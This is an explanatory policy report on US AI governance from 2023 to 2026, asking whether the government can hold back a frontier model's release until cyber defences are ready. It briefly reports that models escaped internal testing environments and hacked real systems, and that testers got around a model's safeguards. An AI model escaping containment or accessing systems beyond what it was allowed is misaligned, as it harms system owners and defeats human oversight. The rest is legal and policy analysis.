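# The 2025 US shift toward AI acceleration and government control over when AI models are released

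## What a government-imposed release hold is

A release hold is a period in which a finished artificial intelligence (AI) model stays out of general use because a government requires or requests it. In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order (a president's directive to federal agencies) on AI. That July his administration published its AI Action Plan, which treats AI as a race for the country to win. In June 2026 the same administration forced two models from the AI company Anthropic offline, although many people had concluded from the 2025 changes that Washington would never make a company hold back a model for security. It is therefore still an open question whether the US government can make a company delay a release until computer defences are ready, and whether the 2025 policy change ruled that out.

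### Flaw-finding models and the stages of release

Release holds concern frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Holds became a practical matter because these models became good at finding errors in software. Some errors let an outsider take over the computer running the program. An exploit is a working method of doing this, and a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

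Finding zero-days took rare expertise before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training could set the model to look for flaws overnight and have a complete exploit by morning. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) were more concerned that, after finding a flaw, the model could turn it into a building block for an attack and join several blocks into a complete attack. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* notes that an attacker could also use the model against weaknesses that are publicly known but unpatched. For example, a hospital that hasn't installed a patch its supplier issued last year is still exposed to the flaw.

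Defenders can use the same skill. Anthropic expects them to gain more than attackers in the long run, but warns that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release such models carelessly. The argument for waiting is that it reduces this short-term risk, because defenders who get the model some months before everyone else can find and fix flaws while few attackers have an equal tool.

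Developers release a model in stages, first to their own staff, then perhaps to a group of selected partners, and only then to the general public. Mythos Preview stopped at the partner stage, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme gave access to large technology, security and financial firms, the Linux Foundation, and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google made a similar choice in September 2026 and gave its Gemini 4 Argon model only a limited release.

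A release hold applies only to the last stage, general release. A model under a hold may already be in use at its developer and dozens of other firms, and internal use has its own dangers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, notes that over the summer of 2026 models from several companies escaped their internal testing environments and in some cases hacked into real systems, which a hold on general release would not have prevented.

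The stages are easy to confuse. Johnson writes that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed a model's public release and also limited employees' use of it. Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a delay to training, which comes before all three stages. The passages Johnson quotes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, are about general release and internal deployment.

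### Six degrees of government involvement

A hypothetical company, Corvid Labs, has finished a model named Magpie that is very good at finding software flaws. The government could have any of six levels of involvement in Magpie's release.

When the government is not involved, Corvid alone decides when to release its model. If its own testers have concerns and it delays the launch by two months, the public waits as long as it would under a two-month government order, but the delay is not a release hold because no government asked for it. The delays that Anthropic and Google chose in autumn 2026 are in this category.

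Under a duty to report, the developer must give the government information, such as test results, but the release date does not depend on how officials react. If Corvid's results alarm officials, it can still put Magpie on sale as planned.

Early access goes further by giving the government or selected defenders the model itself before general release, but they still can't stop the release. Federal testers and an electricity company spend three weeks with Magpie, find forty flaws and patch twenty-five. Corvid then releases the model on schedule while fifteen flaws remain unpatched.

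The main federal body for such testing is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified tests of their models. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its new name and role (Commerce Department, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). In September 2026, Trump ordered a replacement for the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026), and the heading on the office's own page is now *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Most writing on the subject uses the name CAISI.

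Lawyers distinguish early access from stronger degrees of government control. Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review in which the government may see a model for up to 30 days. The law firm WilmerHale stresses in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the order gives the government no veto and that developers still decide when to release their models.

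A requested hold is a release hold that a company accepts at the government's request, without a legal order. For example, Corvid might agree to limit Magpie to twenty approved customers until the autumn after an official telephones to ask. According to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, talks between OpenAI and two White House offices led to such a request in June 2026. One was the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity policy. Corvid could legally refuse, but a company that sells to the government, or fears it, may not feel free to. From outside, it is hard to tell whether a company agreed willingly or gave in to pressure. Whatever the pressure, the hold is not legally compulsory until the government issues an order.

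A one-off compulsory hold comes from a legal order against a named company or model. Suppose Corvid refuses the request, and a week later a letter forbids it to release Magpie without a licence. A rival's equally capable model goes on sale that week because the letter does not name it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export licensing rules for goods, software and technology going to foreign countries or foreign nationals, has a tool of this sort. It can send a company an "is-informed letter", a notice that a named item immediately needs an export licence.

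A standing mandatory hold applies to every model that meets a published test. For example, Congress could pass a law barring the general sale of any model that scores above a set threshold on a federal hacking test until an agency certifies that the country's most important systems have the necessary patches. Magpie and its rival would both have to wait. Corvid would know the threshold before it began training, so it could plan for the delay, which no company can do with a hold imposed by an unexpected letter.

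An essay in Just Security argues for something similar, a regulatory threshold based on hacking ability, which it considers testable. It says the order's main flaw is that the June 2026 review is voluntary. Amodei's proposal, as Johnson reports it, falls between the two compulsory degrees. Under it, new legislation would let CAISI's successor decide when a pause in training is warranted, so the power would be permanent but each pause would need its own decision.

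### What a hold waits for

A government can hold back a model's release until the developer has made the model safer, or until the rest of the world is better defended against attacks. The purpose of the hold determines what must be done before it can end, and who can do it.

Anthropic chose its November delay itself, but the delay is a good example of the first purpose. Amodei wrote that the company's misuse classifiers, programs that detect harmful requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic gave its researchers six more weeks and said it might extend the delay if progress by January was poor. A developer can end this kind of delay through its own work.

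Project Glasswing had the other purpose, cyber readiness, which means that important systems are patched and defended well enough for a more capable model to be released. Anthropic wanted partners to begin securing the most important systems before models of similar ability became widely available. No developer can achieve cyber readiness alone, because it depends on thousands of organisations installing patches, including the rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities that the June 2026 order singles out for help. A hold for this purpose also makes little sense without partner access, since defenders need the model to find the flaws. Once someone else releases an equally capable model, attackers have what they need and further waiting protects very little, even if cyber readiness hasn't been reached.

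Actual cases mix the two. In June 2026 the alarm over Anthropic's models began with a report that testers had got around their safeguards, which is a fault in the model. But Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* quoted an unnamed official who said that any model at that level would have to go through the administration, to ensure that the government's national security apparatus was "hardened enough". Better safeguards would fix the fault but would not meet the official's condition. So a government's decision to hold a model back is, on its own, weak evidence that it did so for cyber readiness.

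### What "politically implausible" means

A release hold is politically implausible if the people with the power to impose one are very unlikely to do so, given their aims, the people they answer to and the consequences they would face. This is a prediction about what those in power will do, and people often confuse it with three other objections to holds.

A hold is unlawful if no statute permits it or the Constitution forbids it. Whether a government will impose one is a separate question, because governments leave many lawful powers unused and sometimes act without lawful power until a court stops them. Section 3(c) of the White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, bears on both questions. It provides that nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Its legal effect is narrow, because it limits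 only its own section and section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies already have. It is better evidence of what the White House intends, since the White House chose to disclaim the power.

A hold is impractical if it could not achieve its purpose, for instance because nobody can measure cyber readiness, and unwise if it does more harm than good. Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department official, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that the June 2026 restrictions were unwise because they damaged American cybersecurity. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, argues that the government does not need coercive powers because developers already submit models for voluntary testing. Even if both are right, the government could still impose a hold; the restrictions Ferren criticized were already in force when he wrote.

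The best evidence that a hold is implausible comes from cases where officials could have imposed one, or something milder, and backed away. In May 2026, the White House planned to sign an order creating a voluntary review of up to 90 days, with no penalties, licensing or preclearance. According to the law firm Jones Walker, David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, passed on Silicon Valley's objections by telephone, and the signing did not go ahead. Trump explained that the order "gets in the way of — you know, we're leading China." *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) points out how deferential the abandoned order was. If officials balked at a voluntary review, a compulsory hold seems even less likely. However, Trump signed a version with a 30-day window twelve days after the planned ceremony, so the episode is evidence of strong resistance but not of a fixed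 refusal.

Evidence on the other side would be a hold imposed by officials who share the goal of winning the race, or a bill for one with serious support in the governing party. A one-off compulsory hold would be strong evidence against the claim that this administration will never compel a company to wait, but much weaker evidence against the claim that Congress will not pass a standing rule, because officials can impose a single hold by letter, without a vote in Congress. A requested hold is ambiguous, since officials who ask for a delay want one but may be unwilling to order it. Speeches are weaker evidence than any of these. In July 2025, CIO Dive reported, Trump promised "to do whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence", and an official who thought a hold would protect the lead could make the same promise.

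### The argument in numbered premises

The reasoning behind the common conclusion runs as follows.

1. The 2023 executive order contained the beginnings of a mandatory hold. It imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, as described in Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, and the White House of the day made standardised evaluations part of its first principle. A government that receives test results could later make release depend on them.
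2. The 2025 revocation and the AI Action Plan removed those beginnings and made winning a race the goal. Sacks said on the day of the plan's publication that "we want the United States to win that race".
3. A hold would cost the United States part of its lead over China, because Chinese developers would keep working while a finished American model waited.
4. Officials who accept that goal and that cost will not impose a hold.

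So mandatory holds for cyber readiness became politically implausible.

The word "became" is justified only if the first two premises are true. If the 2023 order contained no such beginnings, the revocation had none to remove, and holds may have been just as unlikely under Biden. The third premise is about competition with China itself, while the fourth is about what officials believe about that competition. An official who thinks a short hold does little harm, or that a major cyberattack would do the country more, can want to win the race and still order a company to wait. "Mandatory holds" also covers both compulsory degrees, so the argument might succeed for a standing rule but fail for an order against a single company.

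## What the 2023 executive order required and what its revocation removed

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, covered subjects ranging from visas for foreign researchers to healthcare for veterans. Section 4.2 required the companies building the largest AI models to provide information, whereas according to the first premise, the order contained the beginnings of a mandatory hold.

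### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or could easily be modified to do so. One example in the definition was a model that makes powerful cyberattacks possible "through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which fairly describes Mythos Preview. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block such uses.

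A definition like that is hard to apply to a model that doesn't exist yet, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousandth as much. Owners of computing clusters able in theory to perform 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report. At that speed, a cluster would reach the main model threshold in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, so they would take longer.

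A company over the threshold had to describe its current and planned training and how it protected that work from intruders. It had to say who owned and held the model's weights (the learned parameters, which let anyone who copies them run the model) and how it guarded them. It also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and explain what it had done in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to include any results on biological weapons, self-replication, finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits.

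The interim clause of section 4.2 required companies to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", so a company that had run no hacking tests had no hacking results to report. This is weaker than the "AI model testing and reporting requirements" described by the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, and in similar words by other summaries.

The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The part of the Act that Commerce later cited lets the president demand reports, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony, including for studies of whether American industry can support the country's defence. This part doesn't let the president stop a sale.

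### Whether any clause could delay a release

Under the order's operative text, Commerce "shall require" companies to provide "information, reports, or records". Section 4, which contains the order's safety and security measures, does not make a release wait until officials have read those reports or let them forbid one. The statement of principles near the start comes closer in tone to such a requirement, calling for mechanisms to test AI systems and reduce their risks "before they are put to use". But the principles gave agencies no new power, and the order told agencies to follow them only as far as existing law allowed.

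A few clauses could have led to stronger requirements. The Secretary of Homeland Security had to report on models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to recommend ways of regulating "the training, deployment, publication, or use of these models". A rule on deployment or publication could well have been a release hold, though not one concerned with hacking. The Secretary of Commerce had to recommend policy on models whose weights anyone can download. Officials also had to work towards making AI security guidelines compulsory for critical infrastructure, but those would have bound the owners of power grids and water systems, not model developers. These clauses called for advice or later rules, and a release hold would have needed a further decision by someone with the power to impose it.

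The order's cloud computing provisions do come close to a ban. Commerce had to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to cut off any foreign reseller that failed to report foreign customers training large models. The order based these rules on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a much more forceful law than the reporting provision it used for developers' duties. So the drafters knew how to write a prohibition and find a statute to support it, but they did not prohibit model releases.

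The 2023 order also treated cyber defence as a separate task. Section 4.3 required the Defense and Homeland Security departments to run pilot projects, within 180 days, that used AI to find and fix flaws in government software. No clause tied progress on this cyber-readiness work to the release of any model.

### What agencies built on the order

Commerce met its deadline, sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making this one-time survey a regular requirement in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The full text of the proposal is in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

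Suppose Corvid Labs, the hypothetical developer, plans to start training Magpie in June with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It has to email BIS by 15 April, because each quarterly notice covers the next six months. BIS replies with questions, and Corvid has 30 days to answer them. If BIS finds the answers incomplete, Corvid has 14 days to correct them. If BIS asks for clarification, Corvid has seven days to respond. This process produces no test results, because Magpie doesn't exist yet. BIS sends more questions after the July notice, and Corvid answers them while Magpie is still training.

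Training ends in late August. Corvid's testers find that Magpie is alarmingly good at writing exploits, but the company releases it on 20 September anyway. Corvid's next notice is due on 15 October, and its answers to follow-up questions might arrive in mid-November, almost two months after the public got the model. BIS could have asked for information sooner, but Corvid had no duty to delay the release while BIS did so. The proposed rule would have given officials early warning that a large model was coming, but they could have relied on it much less to learn, before release, how dangerous the model was.

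BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that together they would spend about 5,000 hours a year on the reports. It wanted the information mostly to learn whether the defence industry could get these models and rely on them, and whether the government needed "to stimulate development of dual-use foundation models". Only its last reason concerned misuse. Test results would help officials judge whether to invest in countering dangerous capabilities, or in safeguards against theft and misuse by adversaries. The Federal Register notice does not mention delaying a model. The public comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and the rule was still a proposal when Trump took office.

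The US AI Safety Institute, which began work within NIST in February 2024, gave government testers closer access to AI models. Section 4 of Biden's order assigns the writing of test guidance to NIST and names no institute, so the institute's existence did not depend on that section, although Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) says it was set up under the order.

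On 29 August 2024, the government announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety*, 2024). The U.S. AI Safety Institute would receive major new models from each company before and after public release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). It planned to give the companies feedback on safety improvements and to work with its British counterpart. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding (Jackson, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024). They gave the institute early access, but Anthropic could still have released a model that the institute considered unsafe.

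### The two orders of January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) cancelled it along with 77 other orders and memoranda. The new order's opening section is about diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, and doesn't mention AI. The order also directed the heads of two White House policy councils to review all agency actions taken under the 78 documents, and to rescind, replace or amend them where appropriate.

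The White House gave its reasoning about AI three days later, on January 23, in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Biden's order had already been revoked, and section 5 describes it that way, although the first section says the new order "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". The new order required Trump's science adviser, his special adviser on AI and his national security adviser to review every policy, regulation and other action taken under Biden's order, and to identify any that might hinder a new goal, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed, and grant every available exemption in the meantime if they couldn't do so immediately. The order also gave officials 180 days to write what became the AI Action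 Plan.

Under Section 5, officials were to check what agencies had built since 2023 for conflicts with the new goal. They could keep any office or agreement they judged useful to American dominance.

In March Trump wrote to Congress to report the revocation, as the law on national emergencies required. In the letter, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), he added that the national emergency President Barack Obama had declared over malicious cyber activity in April 2015 remained in effect. Biden had used that emergency as the basis for the cloud-computing rules.

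### What lapsed, what survived and what changed its name

| Part of the 2023–24 system | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Developers' duty to report training, weights and test results | Lapsed with the order on 20 January 2025 |
| Proposed rule for quarterly reports | Lost the order it was meant to carry out before it could take effect |
| Instruction to write reporting rules for cloud companies | Lapsed with the order |
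| Defense Production Act power to demand information | Survived the revocation, since only Congress can repeal the Act |
| 2015 national emergency over cyberattacks | Survived |
| Memoranda on how federal agencies buy and use AI | Trump gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise them |
| Testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Survived in renegotiated form |
| US AI Safety Institute | Survived as CAISI from June 2025, and later as CAISSI |

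The agreements survived, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had made agreements too. A spokesperson described the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing", with terms updated to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. Testing before release therefore covered five companies under Trump, up from two under Biden.

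The Commerce Department announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become CAISI. It stayed within NIST and continued to test models, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Its new duties included evaluating foreign adversaries' AI systems and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Lutnick attacked the institute's past in the department's statement, saying that censorship and regulation had long operated "under the guise of national security", but cyber testing, the part of its work most relevant to a release hold, remained a priority.

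Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) also used the newer name, CAISSI, on 12 October, as did ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, in November. The name change followed Trump's order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", so it is not in itself evidence that the office does different work.

### How much a future hold lost

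On one reading, the revocation ended some paperwork but took away no government power to hold back a model's release, because the order had never granted that power. The text of section 4 supports this reading, as does the survival of the institute that tests models. When Lutnick announced the institute's new name in 2025, MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the change as a continuation of its "core mission under a new name". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also observes that certain tasks in the June 2026 order are similar to tasks in Biden's.

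A competing interpretation is that the power to hold a model back develops from knowledge and staff, and that the revocation removed both before that power could develop. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, Carvao (2025) interpreted the name change as a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness.

The case that the revocation weakened the government is stronger for knowledge than for staff. Biden's order made reporting compulsory, while every agreement since has been optional. From January 2025 until the agreements that Axios reported in May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI had neither a duty under the order nor an announced testing agreement. Any of them could have trained a model far above the old threshold without telling BIS. A developer that doesn't sign an agreement can still do so today,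 at least as far as Biden's order is concerned. But the loss was smaller than it sounds, because the proposed rule might have provided the most important facts only after a model's release, and the survey was sent out only once, a year before the revocation.

Most of the office's known staffing troubles came much later and had other causes. ABC News reports that its director lost the job in April 2026, within days of being hired. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next director resigned in July after three months, leaving the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, temporarily in charge. The office has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and by August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its test reports. Any administration could have made these decisions about money and appointments with Biden's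 order still in place.

Two former officials said that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters, citing The Information, wrote that three senior officials were to move there. Critics worry that the administration could tone down the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others expect the move to give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The move might also make it easier to delay a model's release, because the people who test the model would be closer to the people who can order a company to wait.

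How much the government lost depends on whether a compulsory hold is one-off or standing. When officials forced Anthropic's two models offline in June 2026, the reporting duty had been gone for seventeen months, and the alarm had started with testers who got around the models' safeguards. So a one-off hold didn't need Biden's reporting system. A standing hold would need more, because an agency can't apply a published test to every model unless it knows which models exist and has people to score them. Compulsory reports would have been a useful start, and the first premise is probably right only to the extent that the government lost them. A later president could easily restore them by signing a new reporting order on the same legal basis, as long as Congress keeps the Defense Production Act's information powers in force.

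## How the AI Action Plan framed AI as a race

Part of the second premise is that the 2025 changes made winning a race the goal of AI policy. Whether this is true depends on what senior officials said and published in the six months after the revocation. Even if it is true, that goal may not rule out every delay.

### From the Paris speech to the plan

Vice President JD Vance set out the new policy at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He said it would be won by building, and gave power plants and chip factories as examples. He did not discuss when companies should release their models.

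Vance also advised governments to be suspicious when a large company asks for safety regulation, because the rules might benefit the company more than the public. Near the end, he warned that holding back on AI would damage more than just economic growth. He added that safety concerns would not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters".

R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance's speech for promoting "permissionless innovation", in which developers can try things without first asking the government. A compulsory hold on releasing a model is close to the opposite. More than 60 countries signed a joint statement connected with the summit, but the Associated Press (2025) reported that the United States did not.

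Vance promised that the coming action plan would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime". The administration launched it on 23 July, at an event called "Winning the AI Race". The full title of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins with "Winning the Race". Three officials signed the plan: Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, the special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and acting national security adviser. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, then a policy adviser in the White House science office, as the main staff drafter.

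American politicians and companies had talked about an AI race for years. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by Transformer, dates the fear of losing one to 2017, when China's government announced that it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030. By 2018, American technology companies were using the rivalry to argue against regulation. Both political parties adopted the language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Biden's farewell address of January 2025, in which he insisted that America, not China, must lead the world in AI, but also asked for safeguards. Under Trump, the race became the title of the national plan and the main reason for removing rules.

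### The prize and the obstacles

The plan's introduction begins by describing "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". According to the plan, "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem" will win, set global standards, and gain economic and military benefits. The ecosystem consists of the models, chips, applications and users that depend on one another. The White House compares the contest to the space race.

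The plan has three pillars. The first, on innovation, is mostly about removing rules and spreading the use of AI. The second covers infrastructure, including data centres, chip factories and the electricity grid. The third, on diplomacy and security, aims to sell American technology to allies and keep the most sensitive parts from adversaries. GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* counts more than 90 policy actions, while the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations.

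In the AI Action Plan, the White House mentions regulation more often than any other obstacle. It tells agencies to look for rules to repeal and to consider a state's AI laws when they hand out funds. It also objects to environmental permits and what it calls "radical climate dogma". It says Biden's 2023 order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", objecting to the rules it expected to follow from the order as much as to the order itself.

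The AI Action Plan qualifies nearly every attack it makes on regulation. It calls for dismantling "unnecessary" barriers, criticizes "onerous" regulation, and leaves states free to pass "prudent" laws that do not unduly restrict innovation. An official who thought it necessary to hold back a model's release could order this without contradicting the plan. However, such qualifiers are easy to write, and the plan's instruction is to search for rules to remove.

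The plan's account of slow adoption is harder to use as an argument against holds on model releases. According to the White House, the bottleneck "is not necessarily the availability of models, tools, or applications" but how slowly large organisations adopt what already exists, especially in fields such as healthcare. If a hospital takes two years to introduce an AI system, a six-week hold on the newest model will hardly change when its patients benefit.

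### What the security provisions could do to a release date

In its introduction, the AI Action Plan promises to stop criminals and adversaries from misusing or stealing American technology and to watch for unforeseen risks. Four groups of its recommendations are relevant to cyber readiness.

| Provision | What the plan recommends | Could it change a release date? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of frontier models | CAISI leads tests for cyber, chemical, biological and other security risks, "in partnership with" developers | Only if the developer chooses to wait for the results |
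| Information sharing | The Department of Homeland Security sets up a centre that passes warnings about AI security to operators of critical infrastructure, and agencies share the AI vulnerabilities they know of | No, although faster warnings could bring cyber readiness closer |
| Incident response | Agencies and industry add AI to the standards and playbooks of the teams that deal with attacks and failures | No, because the work begins after something has gone wrong |
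| Secure-by-design systems | Defence and intelligence agencies set standards for AI that resists tampering from the start | Not for the public, though a model that fell short might lose government customers |

The evaluations are the part of the plan that comes closest to affecting a release. Suppose CAISI's testers find that Corvid's Magpie can break into the software that banks use for payments. They can tell Corvid and the White House, but the plan gives neither the testers nor the White House a way to stop the launch. Officials would still know enough to ask for a delay, which is how a requested hold might begin.

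The White House argues for these tests on the grounds that America leads, so the risks in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. Someone arguing for a hold could use the same reasoning: if the lead gives the country advance warning, it makes sense to use that warning to repair defences before the danger arrives.

But under the plan, those repairs would come from using AI sooner. It acknowledges that better coding models will help both attackers and defenders, and calls for the operators of power grids, water systems and similar services to adopt AI defensive tools to "stay ahead of emerging threats". Much of the rest is about protecting AI systems from threats such as data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from. It offers little for a utility that is still waiting for patches when a model able to exploit its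 old software goes on sale.

The plan does not propose delaying, licensing or approving models. The permits it discusses are mostly for data centres, chip factories and power supplies, and it calls for agencies to issue them faster. Its clearest statement about who decides on a release is in a section encouraging open-weight models, which anyone can download. There the White House writes that whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer". This refers to the choice between open and closed models, so it is weaker than a general promise. Another section calls on government and industry to weigh the spread of the newest AI against national security. Delaying releases would be one way to do that, but the only action the section lists is helping companies defend their technology against hackers, disloyal employees and other threats.

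The AI Action Plan supports compulsion in other areas. It calls for requiring institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, with enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It also calls for stricter policing of chip exports and new controls on parts for chipmaking machines. Given these measures, its voluntary approach to model testing looks deliberate. However, the plan does not rule out a hold on a model's release. It is also a policy document, not a law, so an official who imposed a hold would depart from the plan without breaking a rule.

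### What agencies carried out in the first year

According to the Wilson Center, by 27 August 2026 agencies had finished a public output for seven of the 103 recommendations, partly carried out 54, and were still working on nine. The auditors could not verify the remaining 33 from public records.

Model testing was one of the areas that had progressed further. CAISI had published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and had assessed the cyber capabilities of a third, Kimi K3, jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute. These reports help officials judge how close China is to the United States in AI, but they don't affect when an American company can release a model. CAISI also tests American models under voluntary agreements, but the Wilson Center lists no published evaluations of them. Its auditors also found no public record of agencies using the published results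 when they buy AI or protect infrastructure.

The recommendation on DNA screening, one of the plan's few firm calls for mandatory security measures, fared worse. The auditors found no new government-wide rules with the enforcement the White House had asked for. Meanwhile, in June 2026, officials used an export control against Anthropic's models, a step the plan never proposed. Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, wrote that the document's emphasis on national security now seemed prescient but that the White House's handling of security flaws had "veered" from it. That departure is a good reason not to treat the plan as a reliable forecast of what the administration will do under pressure.

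### How race language shifts the burden of proof

If AI is a race, success is measured by time. This makes the drawback of a proposal to wait easier to see than its benefit, because people can count the days lost but not the attacks prevented.

Suppose an official wants Magpie held for eight weeks so that hospitals can install patches. If the government put safety first, Corvid would have to show that the hospitals were ready. If it puts winning first, the official has to show that the patching is worth more than the eight-week lead the delay would give up. The official can't prove that, because it depends on attacks that may not come and on rivals whose progress is partly secret. Corvid couldn't prove its case under the other approach either, so the same evidence leads to a different decision depending on who has to supply the proof.

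Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the result the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk through oversight, or "win first, tidy up later". Once politicians equate leadership in AI with national security, a policy choice with several reasonable answers starts to look like a question of survival. Ford (2025) noted in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, on the day the plan was published, that it treats AI dominance as a foundation of national security. Rubio went further in a White House (2025) statement, calling victory in the race "non-negotiable". If that is literally true, no amount of cyber readiness can justify giving up any of the lead.

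Abiri argues that the Regulation Sacrifice depends on three assumptions. The first is that a lead gained through speed will last. Abiri doubts this because the measured performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months, according to figures from early 2025. The second is that regulation greatly slows innovation, but Abiri replies that good rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. The third is that racing without safeguards makes a country safer overall, whereas Abiri expects it to spread dangerous capabilities to adversaries.

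The reply about innovation is the weakest when the rule is a hold on a model's release. Abiri acknowledges that much of the research behind that reply concerns environmental regulation, where a standard can push a firm to invent a cleaner engine. A hold delays a finished product, and it is hard to see what a developer would invent in response, except perhaps better safeguards to get the hold lifted.

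Other critics question whether the race exists. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that US-associated actors almost entirely constructed the story that China is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly argues that the real contest is among mostly US-based companies. If so, the type of hold matters a great deal, because only a standing mandatory hold would keep those companies in roughly the same order.

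In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, at least in public. They think American talk of a race could provoke China to join one. Abiri sees a stronger sense of rivalry in Beijing, where President Xi Jinping has urged the Communist Party to master core AI technologies. These positions are compatible, because a government can compete hard over chips and applications without trying to reach superintelligence first.

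American officials' beliefs matter more for predicting holds, though, than who is right about China. Rendall and colleagues report that Trump was still writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026, three months after the administration had forced Anthropic's models offline. The race language had not prevented that compulsory hold.

### Whether a race rules out delay

China's rules suggest that a government can take the AI race seriously and still regulate the technology. According to Abiri, Beijing dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI in July 2023, partly to support the industry, but kept mandatory security assessments and algorithm filings with the state.

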